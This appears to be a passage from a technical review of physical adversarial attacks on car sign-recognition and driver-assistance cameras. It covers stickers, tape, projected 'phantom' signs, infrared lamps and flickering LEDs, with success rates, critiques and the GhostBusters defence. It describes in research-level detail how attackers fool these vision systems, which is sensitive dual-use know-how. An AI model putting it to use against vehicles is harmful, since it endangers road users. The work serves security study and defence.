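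The RP2 team replied the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). It reported that two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign hid it from YOLO v2 until the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The note included a video but no success rates or full description of the method. The team's article for a general audience, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* on Robohub, stated the result more strongly, saying that YOLO missed the sign in almost all the frames, and raised the possibility of a crash at a junction.

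The full paper, published in 2018, gave more modest figures. The researchers filmed each sign from 30 feet (9 metres) until it left the picture and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and also tested them on Faster R-CNN, which they treated as an unknown model.

| Change to the sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
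| Poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster over the whole sign | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Stickers could therefore work, at least on the detector the attacker had used. The 2018 paper gives no rates for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so these numbers include any frames in which the detectors would have missed the sign anyway. The version of Faster R-CNN tested also had a default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign that it recognised with 70% confidence would have counted as hidden. Even so, the stickers hid the sign from it in fewer than one in five outdoor frames.

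In the same paper, Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. Several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames filmed from within 10 feet (3 metres). They called these results preliminary. They had spent much less time on this attack, and its success depended heavily on the sticker's size and the camera's movement.

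### ShapeShifter: an approach of 60 metres

In April 2018, before the RP2 team published its full paper, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. They objected to the earlier Illinois sign because its low contrast against the background made it hard even for people to see. On their own signs, they changed only the red area and left the white word "STOP" intact, so a person would notice the odd colours but could still read the sign.

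Faster R-CNN works in two stages and has no fixed grid of boxes. The first stage proposes regions and discards those that overlap too much, and the second labels the rest. The discarding step has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, held the surviving regions fixed, and computed how to change the sign so that the second stage would mislabel all of them. They repeated this with new regions, random backgrounds and random distortions at every step, and minimised the average loss over the regions.

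The researchers made three altered stop signs. The first was designed to make the detector see a person, the second a sports ball, and the third anything other than a stop sign. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They tested angles of up to 60 degrees only at the shortest distance, and took all photographs beyond 20 feet head-on. The detector labelled the first sign a person in 87% of the photographs and failed to rank "stop sign" first in 93%. It labelled the second a sports ball in 40% and failed to rank "stop sign" first in 93%. The third sign succeeded in 73%. Fainter versions of the same patterns did much worse, with the faint "person" sign succeeding in only 13%.

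Chen and colleagues then set each altered sign beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards them from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h), filming with a phone. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame. Across the three videos, it recognised the altered signs in 1 of 1,217 frames. It mostly detected nothing, but it gave the intended false label in 47% of the frames for the person sign and 36% for the sports ball sign.

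This test is the clearest answer to the argument that a car's changing distance from a sign defeats the attack. One printed sign stayed effective throughout an approach, with a control sign in the same picture, so a majority vote over the frames would still have been wrong. The speeds were low and the camera wasn't part of a car's own system, but neither fact explains why the two signs produced different results.

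The patterns transferred unevenly to seven other detectors trained on COCO. The person sign worked against three of them, which found a stop sign in only 1, 2 and 4 of the 15 indoor photographs. The other four found one in 11 to 15. The untargeted sign, which the original detector had never recognised during the drive, failed almost completely. Six of the seven detectors recognised it in all 15 photographs, and the seventh did so in 12. An attacker who did not know which detector a car used could not have relied on any of these signs.

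### Longer distances and wider angles

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to extend the range in *Seeing isn't Believing*. Their attack, usually called SIB, appeared at a security conference in 2019, and researchers later tested it on commercially available cars. It combines stickers that hide a stop sign with a poster that makes one appear. The stickers cover 20% to 25% of the sign, and the poster measures 60 by 60 cm.

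For the stickers, they made two additions to the usual method. The first was to compute the pattern on realistic backgrounds. They had noticed that a detector recognises a stop sign more readily outdoors and on a pole, so random backgrounds make the sign too easy to hide. They collected suitable street scenes through an image search and inserted the altered sign where a real one would stand. With this change, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 53% of frames, up from 31%, in head-on tests from 5 to 25 metres.

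The second addition acts on the detector's hidden layers, which compute features of the image before the final layer turns them into boxes and labels. The attacker minimises

C + p + 0.1/D,

where C is the confidence of the box, p is the probability of a stop sign, and D measures how far the sticker has shifted the hidden features from those of a clean sign. A larger D lowers the last term, so the attack disturbs the features early on as well as the final answer. This raised the average from 53% to 60%.

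The poster has to work both when it is a few pixels wide and when it fills much of the picture. Zhao and colleagues put one pattern inside another, so that the whole poster works at long distances and its centre works at short ones. Both target the part of YOLO v3 that detects small objects, which works from fewer pixels and is easier to mislead.

They filmed the signs outdoors from 5 to 25 metres at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, in cloud and in sun. The stickers worked better from far away, hiding the sign in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They also worked better at 60 degrees (83%) than head-on (60%). The poster worked better up close. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres from every angle, but in sunshine the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres because of reflections.

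Zhao and colleagues also filmed from a car that started 25 metres away. At 30 km/h, the stickers hid the sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% during a left turn at a crossroads. The poster hid it in 76% and 78% of frames, respectively. Rates were similar at 6 km/h, from 63% to 81%.

The paper's headline success rate of 92.4% comes from an indoor test of the stickers, and the corresponding outdoor rate was 53%. In the outdoor video, however, the success rate was at least 93% over the best run of 100 consecutive frames at more than 10 metres. This hand-picked run overstates the attack's overall success, but it also shows how strongly the errors cluster.

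SIB transferred better than ShapeShifter when the attacker used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate model. Stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while stickers computed on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20%.

### What remained of the distance argument

Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks they tested. Patterns computed for a single picture lost their effect as the camera moved, and patterns computed for a classifier did not carry over to standard detectors. But they were wrong to expect the same of physical attacks in general. They had left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and within a year ShapeShifter built one against a detector known to the attacker.

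They also trusted majority voting because they expected an attack to be weakest at long range, so that the vote would begin with many correct frames as soon as the sign became large enough to detect. But SIB's stickers were strongest at long range, partly because a small sign is hard to detect anyway, so the vote would begin with misses. If the detector first finds the sign at 10 metres, a car at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time, however many correct frames follow.

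Viewing conditions still limit newer attacks. *AngleRoCL* (2025) notes that most existing stop-sign patches work only from a fixed or narrow range of angles. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces DiffSign, an appearing attack with an overall success rate of 83.3% across distances, angles and lighting. For a false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% on sunny days but 47.8% at night, with the largest drops at long distances.

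None of the experiments from 2017 to 2019 connected the detector to software that tracks signs or applies the brakes. Eykholt and colleagues noted that they had attacked the detector in isolation, and they left open whether its errors would get through a full control system.

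## Tape and projected signs: tests on production driver-assistance cameras, 2019–2020

Production cars contain tracking, display and cruise control software that the detector experiments left out. From 2019, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the security company McAfee showed false signs to such systems. They could not inspect the networks inside, but they could watch the dashboard and see whether the car braked or accelerated. A strip of tape fooled these systems, as did ordinary pictures of signs and people.

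### From a webcam to a Tesla

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that ended with tests on a camera from Mobileye, a supplier of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) then owned by Intel. The team first reproduced published sticker attacks on its own sign classifier, which used images from a webcam. One set of stickers made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane".

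Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team switched to speed limit signs, which some cars used. The team's classifier recognised a clean 35 mph sign with 96% confidence but labelled one with stickers as 45 mph. The same attack worked on three standard image networks.

The researchers then tried stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. With four stickers on the 35 sign, the dashboard showed 85. The team removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, and got down to a single piece of black electrical tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long. The tape extended the middle bar of the 3, and the dashboard still showed 85.

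McAfee wanted to know whether an attack developed on an open model would transfer to a closed one, but the tape result makes that hard to answer. The laboratory classifier had read 45 and the car read 85, and tape alone was enough to fool the car, without the carefully placed stickers. The stickers may have worked on the Mobileye camera simply because they changed the shape of a digit, rather than because the attack transferred. Testing this would require comparing computed stickers with arbitrary ones of the same size on the same car.

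### What the cruise control did

McAfee next looked for a car function that would act on the false limit. It learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that the cruise control could adopt the speed limit found by a feature called Speed Assist. In the first version, the driver set this speed by tapping the cruise control lever twice.

In McAfee's video, the car rolls slowly towards the taped sign and the display changes to 85. The driver then switches on the cruise control and the car accelerates towards 85 mph (137 km/h), but the driver brakes well before it reaches that speed. *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) reports that the test ends at 50 mph, which is still above the real limit of 35. *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. That figure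 is the difference between 35 and 85, and the car in McAfee's video did not reach 85.

The attack succeeded at the system level, because the tape changed both the display and the car's speed. As far as McAfee could tell, though, it worked only with the first version of the cruise control and only after the driver double-tapped. A car already cruising at 35 would presumably have passed the sign at 35. Stumpf points out that the cruise control responded mainly to the car ahead, so the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped vehicles.

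Tesla used the EyeQ3 from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that around 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Audi, Mazda and Nissan had also used the chip, but Stumpf knew of no similar test on their cars.

McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, more than four months before it published. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said in its defence that the altered sign could fool a human too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The company said autonomous cars would also check camera readings against other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

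McAfee noted that many people who saw the taped sign did not realise it had been altered. That does not fully answer Mobileye, since a person who read the number as 85 would not notice the alteration either. But a human driver on an ordinary 35 mph street has good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit, whereas the car displayed it and let the cruise control use it.

McAfee also tested the tape on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and it did not fool the camera. The team called this testing "very limited". Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs. The successful attack therefore applies to one generation of camera, and tests across several car models came later.

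### Projected signs on a Mobileye display

The Ben-Gurion team projected a false sign rather than altering a real one. It started with the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that can be added to an existing car. The device warns the driver but cannot steer or brake. The team released a first account as *MobilBye* (2019) and presented a workshop paper in February 2021.

In that paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, drove a Renault Captur towards a white screen at about 25 km/h while a portable projector showed a speed limit sign on it. They varied one property at a time to find out what the device checked:

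- **Colour:** It accepted every colour scheme they tried, including black and white.
- **Shape:** It rejected a speed limit in all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a hexagon and a star.
- **Size:** It missed signs less than 16 cm across. It detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away.
- **Light:** The attack could work at any hour of the day, but it worked best in the evening and at night.
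- **Duration:** A sign shown for 100 milliseconds was enough. Shorter projections failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

Nassi and colleagues also projected 21 unusual speed limits. The device displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. They concluded that it converts invalid limits to similar ones rather than ignoring them. Their results only partly support this, because the device ignored 15 of the 21.

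For a more realistic test, the team mounted the projector on a drone and projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building as the Renault drove past. The car's display showed 90 on a 30 km/h road. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that Mobileye executives said this revealed no flaw, since the camera had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. They considered this level of recognition sufficient for semi-autonomous cars too, which could compare it with other inputs such as GPS.

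### Phantoms in front of a Tesla

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, defines a phantom as a picture without depth, projected or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. For this paper, the team moved on to a Tesla Model X, which could act on what its camera detected. They tested it with two later generations of Autopilot hardware, HW2.5 and HW3, neither of which used the Mobileye chip from McAfee's test.

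On a closed road, the researchers projected a human figure onto the surface in front of the HW2.5 car, which was driving at 18 mph (29 km/h) on cruise control. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h), even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could have shown that nothing was there. Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* describes another test, in which the car followed projected lane markings in an unsafe direction until the driver braked and took over. The projectors cost $200 to $300, and one produced only 100 lumens, far less than a household light bulb.

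Tesla's stop-sign recognition was still experimental when the first tests took place. The researchers told Threatpost, for its article *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, that they had therefore left their projected stop signs out of the paper. Tesla declined to comment on how a car would behave after someone had modified its internal configuration. The researchers replied that the experimental code had not affected the braking or the steering.

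The researchers next measured how long a false stop sign had to last. They placed a screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and played 24 videos on it at 24 frames a second. The sign appeared for one frame (41 milliseconds) at a time in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. They varied when the sign appeared within each second so that its timing would not affect the result.

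The Tesla detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The ten-frame video showed the sign only 15 times, so the exact threshold is somewhat uncertain. The Mobileye 630 detected a sign shown for an eighth of a second, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that Cyber@BGU reposted.

Such a delay is consistent with software that waits for several matching frames before it accepts a sign. An attacker who knows the waiting time only has to show the picture for slightly longer than that. Carmakers cannot extend the wait much, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second.

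The final test used the HW3 car and a 42-inch television, which stood in for a digital billboard on a closed campus road. The researchers inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement for half a second. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, stopped in the middle of the road. The project's web page gives the duration as 125 milliseconds, but the team's detailed description gives 500, which fits the measured threshold better.

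This is stronger evidence of a system-level effect than McAfee's test, because the driver did not have to do anything after the false sign appeared. It was still a demonstration with one car, on a small road, using a screen the researchers positioned themselves. Tesla told the team that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. Mirsky replied that many people do not use it that way.

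### Why these attacks needed no optimisation

The printed patterns in the earlier experiments exploited the sensitivities of a particular network, and many failed on a different one. Tape across a 3 is a more general attack because it makes the digit look more like an 8, which could confuse any reader, human or machine. McAfee arrived at the tape design by simplifying computed stickers, but someone without a model or gradients could have thought of it.

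A phantom does not alter a sign, so there is no change to compute (d in the earlier notation). The network labels a picture of a stop sign "stop sign", which correctly describes the picture. The mistake is treating the picture as a physical sign that applies to the car. The researchers blame the training data, which contain many real signs but no projected ones labelled as fake.

An attacker who projects a sign needs no surrogate model and does not have to worry about transfer, because any detector that recognises stop signs is a potential target. Training a network to resist small pixel changes would not help. But people can recognise the sign too, so the attacker has to show it briefly or where drivers are unlikely to look. The Ben-Gurion team wrote an algorithm to find the least noticeable place for it in an advertisement. The team also suggested infrared projection, and other groups later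 attacked signs with invisible light.

Cars also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) includes pictures of a Tesla that displayed a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. The paper also describes traffic signs hidden in printed advertisements, which a Mobileye 630 PRO identified as real. This attack requires neither a projector nor access to a billboard's computer.

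Other sensors can help, but they involve a tradeoff. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes if the camera alone detects an obstacle. If the car braked only when a second sensor also detected the obstacle, it would ignore phantoms but also some real hazards that the second sensor missed. Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that cars with lidar had solved this problem, because lidar measures distances with laser light and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. The Ben-Gurion team did not test such a car. Lidar should easily show that a projected pedestrian is not a solid object. A stop sign on a billboard is harder to rule out because the billboard is a real surface, so the software would have to check whether that surface has the shape and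 position of a sign.

### A detector for phantoms

The researchers also built a countermeasure, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera. When the car's detector reports a sign, four small neural networks each examine a different property of the image:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A pole is a plausible place and the middle of the road is not.
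- The surface network looks at the cropped sign in colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture has shifted since the previous frame. As the car approaches, a sign on a pole shifts differently from the houses behind it, while a sign projected on a wall moves with the wall.

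A fifth network combines the internal outputs of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. The team chose this design because a single network might rely almost entirely on brightness, the easiest clue, and fail when that clue was missing.

To train GhostBusters, the researchers filmed real signs from a car at night and then drove past signs they had projected onto nine different surfaces. They used 20,432 of these images for training and 5,108 for testing, plus a separate set of 20,658 street images for the context network. GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms when its threshold was set so that it rejected no real sign in the test. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. When the researchers combined GhostBusters with seven published sign detectors, the phantoms' average success rate fell from about 90% to less than 1%. Checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds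 on a desktop graphics card.

The zero false alarms matter as much as the 99.4%, because a car that rejects a real stop sign as a phantom has in effect missed it. But the test was too small to show that such errors are very rare. Even if all 5,108 test images had contained real signs, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700. The real signs also came only from night drives, so the false alarm rate in daylight is unknown. The phantoms were all projections, so the test did not cover signs shown on a digital billboard, the attack that stopped the HW3 Tesla.

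To test against an attacker who knows about GhostBusters, the team ran eight white-box attacks on the networks. The combined system was on average more than 50% more accurate than the individual networks. Depth is a useful clue because an attacker can compute the pixels of a projection but has little control over how the wall behind it moves in the camera image. However, a flat screen on a roadside post might imitate a real sign quite well.

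### Malicious use on public roads

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote in January 2020 that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They thought the risk of exposure deterred attackers, and that a drone or a hacked billboard would reduce that risk. In February 2021, the workshop paper on the Mobileye 630 also stated that the attacks from recent studies had not appeared in the wild. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, told Beene that malicious use was "quite improbable" before truly autonomous cars arrived.

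Evidence for the following years is much thinner. In *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, a post of 7 November 2026, Laskov recommends Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone's survey of attacks on vehicle vision systems. The post gives examples of attack techniques and mentions no malicious incident on a public road, but it is a short recommendation, not a record of incidents. None of these accounts documents a malicious attack, but those dated after February 2021 do not rule one out.

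An attack could also go unrecognised, because tape on a sign looks like vandalism and a projected image leaves nothing for an investigator to find. Mirsky expected that a driver whose car braked for a phantom would not understand why. Hackers have already broken into digital billboards, though no known case involved false traffic signs aimed at cars.

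## Attacks with light: lasers, infrared lamps and flickering LEDs

Drivers could see the Ben-Gurion team's projected signs if they looked in the right direction. From 2024, other groups attacked sign recognition with light that people do not notice because it is infrared or flickers too fast. In most of these attacks, the light falls on a real sign and appears as a pattern in the camera's image.

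### What cameras record and people miss

Humans can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, at the red end of the spectrum, while camera chips respond up to about 1,000 nanometres. Each pixel measures only how much light reaches it, so the chip needs tiny red, green and blue filters over the pixels to record colour. These filters let some infrared through, so a patch of infrared light appears in the picture in a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

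Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light. Some car cameras omit it to work better at night, but nobody outside the industry knows how many. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, note that manufacturers seldom disclose this and name the Tesla Model 3 as a car without the filter. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, say that most modern vehicles often lack one, but both papers cite the same 2021 study for the Tesla.

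Flicker attacks depend on the rolling shutter found in most car cameras, which exposes the picture row by row from top to bottom. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked a camera that starts a new row every 30 microseconds and takes about 33 milliseconds to get through all 1,088 rows.

Suppose a lamp flickers 500 times a second, so that it is on for one millisecond and off for the next. People stop noticing flicker at 50 to 90 cycles a second, so the lamp looks steady to them. The camera starts exposing about 33 rows each millisecond. If each row's exposure is very short, the picture shows alternating bright and dark stripes, each about 33 rows high.

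A longer exposure blurs the stripes. A row exposed for one millisecond can catch all, part or none of a flash, so the brightness rises and falls gradually down the picture. At two milliseconds, every row catches one full cycle of light and dark, so all the rows receive the same amount of light and the stripes disappear.

The car's movement complicates the attack because the number of stripes on the sign changes as the car approaches. With the lens Guo and colleagues used, a stop sign 76 cm high fills about 100 rows of the image at 30 metres and 300 at 10 metres. The lamp in the example would put one and a half pairs of stripes on the distant sign and four and a half on the near one. The stripes also drift between frames. At 30 frames a second, the lamp completes 16⅔ cycles per frame, so each frame starts at a different point in the cycle. A classifier might then give a different wrong label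 every few frames, and tracking software could discard those labels.

### A laser spot on the sign

Earlier attacks with invisible light or lasers, including some on traffic lights, had to keep a beam on the camera lens of a moving car. Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at the sign instead, so the laser could stay still. The laser makes a round spot, and the attacker can choose only the spot's position, size and brightness. The researchers photographed sample spots, used the photos to simulate others, and searched for the spot that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. They averaged over random changes in angle and brightness, as in expectation over transformation. The search uses the model's confidence scores but not its weights.

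In indoor tests with the camera and the laser 3 metres from the sign, the computed spots succeeded in every trial against eight combinations of sign and model. The models included the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO v3 and small classifiers trained on GTSRB, LISA and ARTS. Spots in random places fooled the models in at most 20% of trials with a stop sign, but in 10% to 100% with a speed limit sign. Sato and colleagues think the difference comes from contrast, since the spot stands out more on white than on red. Because almost any bright spot fooled some models on the speed limit sign, the stop sign results better show how much the computation helps.

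Distance was again a problem with the stop sign. A spot computed for YOLO v3 at 6 metres always worked at 6 metres and never at 4, 5 or 7. When tested on classifiers other than the one used to compute them, the spots never fooled DenseNet121 or ResNet-50 on the stop sign but fooled both every time on the speed limit sign.

In the driving tests, the car approached the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The classifiers misread the sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and 80% to 100% by day. The researchers could not safely drive faster at their site. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than 12 metres to stop, so at that speed even a correct reading would have come too late.

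Sato and colleagues recorded an illuminance (the amount of light falling on a surface) of only 982 lux in their daytime tests, whereas Guo and colleagues put direct sunlight on a sign at over 100,000 lux. Even at 982 lux, Sato's team had to halve the distance between the laser and the sign, from 3 metres to 1.5. The team does not expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a laser of the most hazardous class, which it did not test for safety reasons. The often-quoted range of 25 metres between laser and sign comes from a separate test with a stationary camera, in which the success rate fell to zero beyond that distance.

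An attacker with a single round spot has little control over which wrong label the classifier gives. In the night drives with the speed limit sign, one classifier was wrong in every frame but never gave the label predicted in simulation.

### Stripes that stay in place

Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe to stop the stripes from drifting. A coloured LED lamp lights the sign, and a roadside tracker measures the car's distance. The system matches the flicker to the camera's frame rate and stretches the pattern as the sign grows in the picture. It cannot detect when each frame begins, however, so the stripes land at an unknown height on the sign and the attacker cannot choose the label.

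A second version lets the attacker choose it, but requires a sensor fixed to the camera's wiring inside the victim's car. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest garage could install one. Someone with that access could also tamper with the car more directly, so the version without the sensor is the more realistic threat.

The target was a classifier trained on GTSRB, behind a YOLO detector. The stripes did not affect the detector, which went on finding the sign. The team drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, with the sign 32 to 10 metres from the camera. These are the averages for patterns computed with full knowledge of the classifier:

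| Version | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main or intended wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe without the sensor | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe with the sensor | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

In the last row, the intended label was "priority road", which means the opposite of "stop". Without the sensor, the median run had 96.8% of frames misclassified, well above the average, so the attack usually worked almost completely but sometimes failed badly. An attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs did slightly worse, averaging 73.4% for any wrong label without the sensor and 82.4% for the intended label with it. The 94% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the best run. Tests at 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed.

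Some signs were harder to attack because of their shape. In a stationary test, the classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames under the white-box attack but in none under the black-box attack, probably because no other common sign is an upside-down triangle.

The team varied the camera's exposure time in a scale model of the road. The attack worked across the range of distances with exposures of 1/750 of a second or less. At 1/500 it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the intended label. Longer exposures smear each flash over more rows of the image. In 1/250 of a second the camera starts exposing 133 rows, which is more than the full height of a sign 30 metres away. Strong ambient light also weakens the attack because it overpowers the light from the lamp.

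### Choosing the false label with an infrared lamp

Zimmer and colleagues wanted to control which label the sign receives, which a laser spot does not allow, without needing a sensor in the car. They shone an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film onto the sign. Dark squares on the film block the infrared from parts of the sign, so the camera records a pattern of normal and discoloured areas. The equipment cost less than $50.

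To find the mosaic, a program starts with squares in random places, moves some of them, and keeps the change only if the classifier's scores shift towards the intended label. It moves fewer squares as the search continues. In simulations with German speed limit signs in near darkness, it needed about 128 queries on average to make the classifier read a sign as "20", and succeeded with 96% of the images.

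For the physical tests, the team computed ten patterns for each goal and measured an average of 1,000 lux on the sign. The stationary camera stood 4 metres from the sign, or 7 metres for the hiding attack. In the driving tests the car started 30 metres away.

| Goal | Stationary, indoors | Stationary, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
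| A higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| A stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The stationary figures are counted by pattern, so 80% means eight out of ten patterns, and the driving figures are counted by frame. The last row is for the detector YOLO v8, and the other rows are for a small classifier given cropped images.

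These are the strongest driving results of the infrared attacks. In one video, 162 of 163 frames had the same intended label, so a tracker that looks for inconsistent readings would have found almost nothing to reject. The lamp is less effective in daylight, though. In simulations of brighter surroundings, the success rate for making a German stop sign look like a speed limit fell from 69% at 2,000 lux to 57% at 3,000 and 15% at 4,000. Daylight under an overcast midday sky can exceed 4,000 lux.

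Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker would not need access to the car's own classifier, because a pattern computed on one classifier can also fool another. In their transfer tests, this happened in 56% to 77% of cases. But the tests were digital and assumed near darkness. They also counted any wrong label as a success, so they do not show that an attacker could choose the label an unknown classifier assigns.

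### A picture drawn by spinning lights

Some advertising displays spin a row of lights on a blade so fast that it looks like a solid disc. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put such a display, fitted with infrared LEDs, in front of a sign. People see the sign through the spinning blades, while a camera without an infrared-blocking filter records a bright disc or a pair of wedges on it. An attacker can switch the lights on remotely when a particular car approaches.

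The camera records the full shape only if its exposure lasts at least one turn of the blade. The attack therefore needs the long exposures that cameras use at dusk and at night, whereas GhostStripe needs short ones. Kühr and colleagues rule out bright daylight because the blade would have to spin extremely fast.

They tested 12 classifiers and detectors at 5 to 20 metres. A 30 cm disc-shaped display on a stop sign fooled a ResNet-50 trained on GTSRB in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and in all frames at night under car headlamps. Most of the models they had not used to choose the display's position read the stop sign correctly at 5 metres but failed further away. The exception was Faster R-CNN, which the full disc did not fool at any distance. When they moved the disc to cover part of the letter S, ResNet-50 misread only 1% of frames at 5 metres and 5% at 10 metres.

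In an indoor car park, the researchers drove towards a 30 km/h sign from 30 metres away, at no more than 10 km/h, with a 15 cm display attached to the sign. Over five runs, the seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames. Results also varied between runs for the same network. ResNet-50 misread 28% of frames in one run and 64% in another.

In the stationary tests, the team also filmed each sign with the blades spinning and the lights off. With a few exceptions, the models then made almost no errors, so the infrared light caused the misreadings, not the hardware in front of the sign. Few of the other physical experiments have such a close control.

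The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". On German roads that sign is an empty white disc with a red ring, which is roughly what remains of a speed limit sign when glare hides the number. At least on the speed limit sign, the attack may therefore work largely by hiding the number, with little need for a pattern tuned to a particular network. That would help explain why it transfers so well.

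### Pulses that corrupt the picture itself

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that disrupts how a camera assembles its picture, whereas the attacks so far add a pattern to a sign for a network to misread. Many cameras produce high-dynamic-range (HDR) images by quickly taking several exposures of different lengths and merging them. Short exposures keep the detail in bright areas and long ones keep it in dark areas. This method relies on the light staying the same throughout, but a pulsed lamp aimed at the camera adds more light to some exposures than to others.

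This can make the picture darker, even though the attacker adds light. A simple camera might blend a short and a long exposure and ignore washed-out pixels. At night, a pedestrian's coat might have a brightness of 5 out of 255 in the short exposure and 80 in the long one, so the blend relies on the long one. If a pulse washes out the long exposure, only the short one is left, and the coat comes out almost black. Real cameras use more complicated, proprietary methods, and the eight that the researchers tested responded differently. Some pictures became too bright or lost contrast. An iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark images in 50.0% of frames and a Wyze security camera in 33.7%.

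On the Wyze camera, the pulses triggered the built-in response to low visibility in 10 of 10 trials. A steady light, or one flashing at random, never triggered it, so the timing of the pulses had an effect beyond dazzling the camera.

The team also tested the comma 3X, a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars and runs the open-source software OpenPilot. With the device stationary outdoors, the area around a traffic cone was severely darkened in 23.0% of frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. The screen showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that had appeared in the control trials. None of the four sign attacks demonstrated such a system-level effect on the display. Domeke and colleagues do not claim to know which part of the software caused the effect. Because nothing was moving, the test also does not show what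 a car would have done.

The attack does not depend on any particular network or sign, and the attacker does not need to know the camera's exact timing. But the lamp needs a direct line of sight to the camera, and the effect is strongest in the dark, at short range and with the lamp pointing almost straight at the lens. The attacker also cannot control what the car reads, so the attack is more like blinding the camera than planting a false sign.

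### Light compared with stickers

An attacker can switch on a light for just one car, whereas a sticker affects every car that passes. The light leaves no trace on the sign, although the spinning display is a partial exception because it stays mounted on or in front of the sign. The attack may still leave evidence in the car, because the false colours and stripes are plainly visible in any camera images the car stores.

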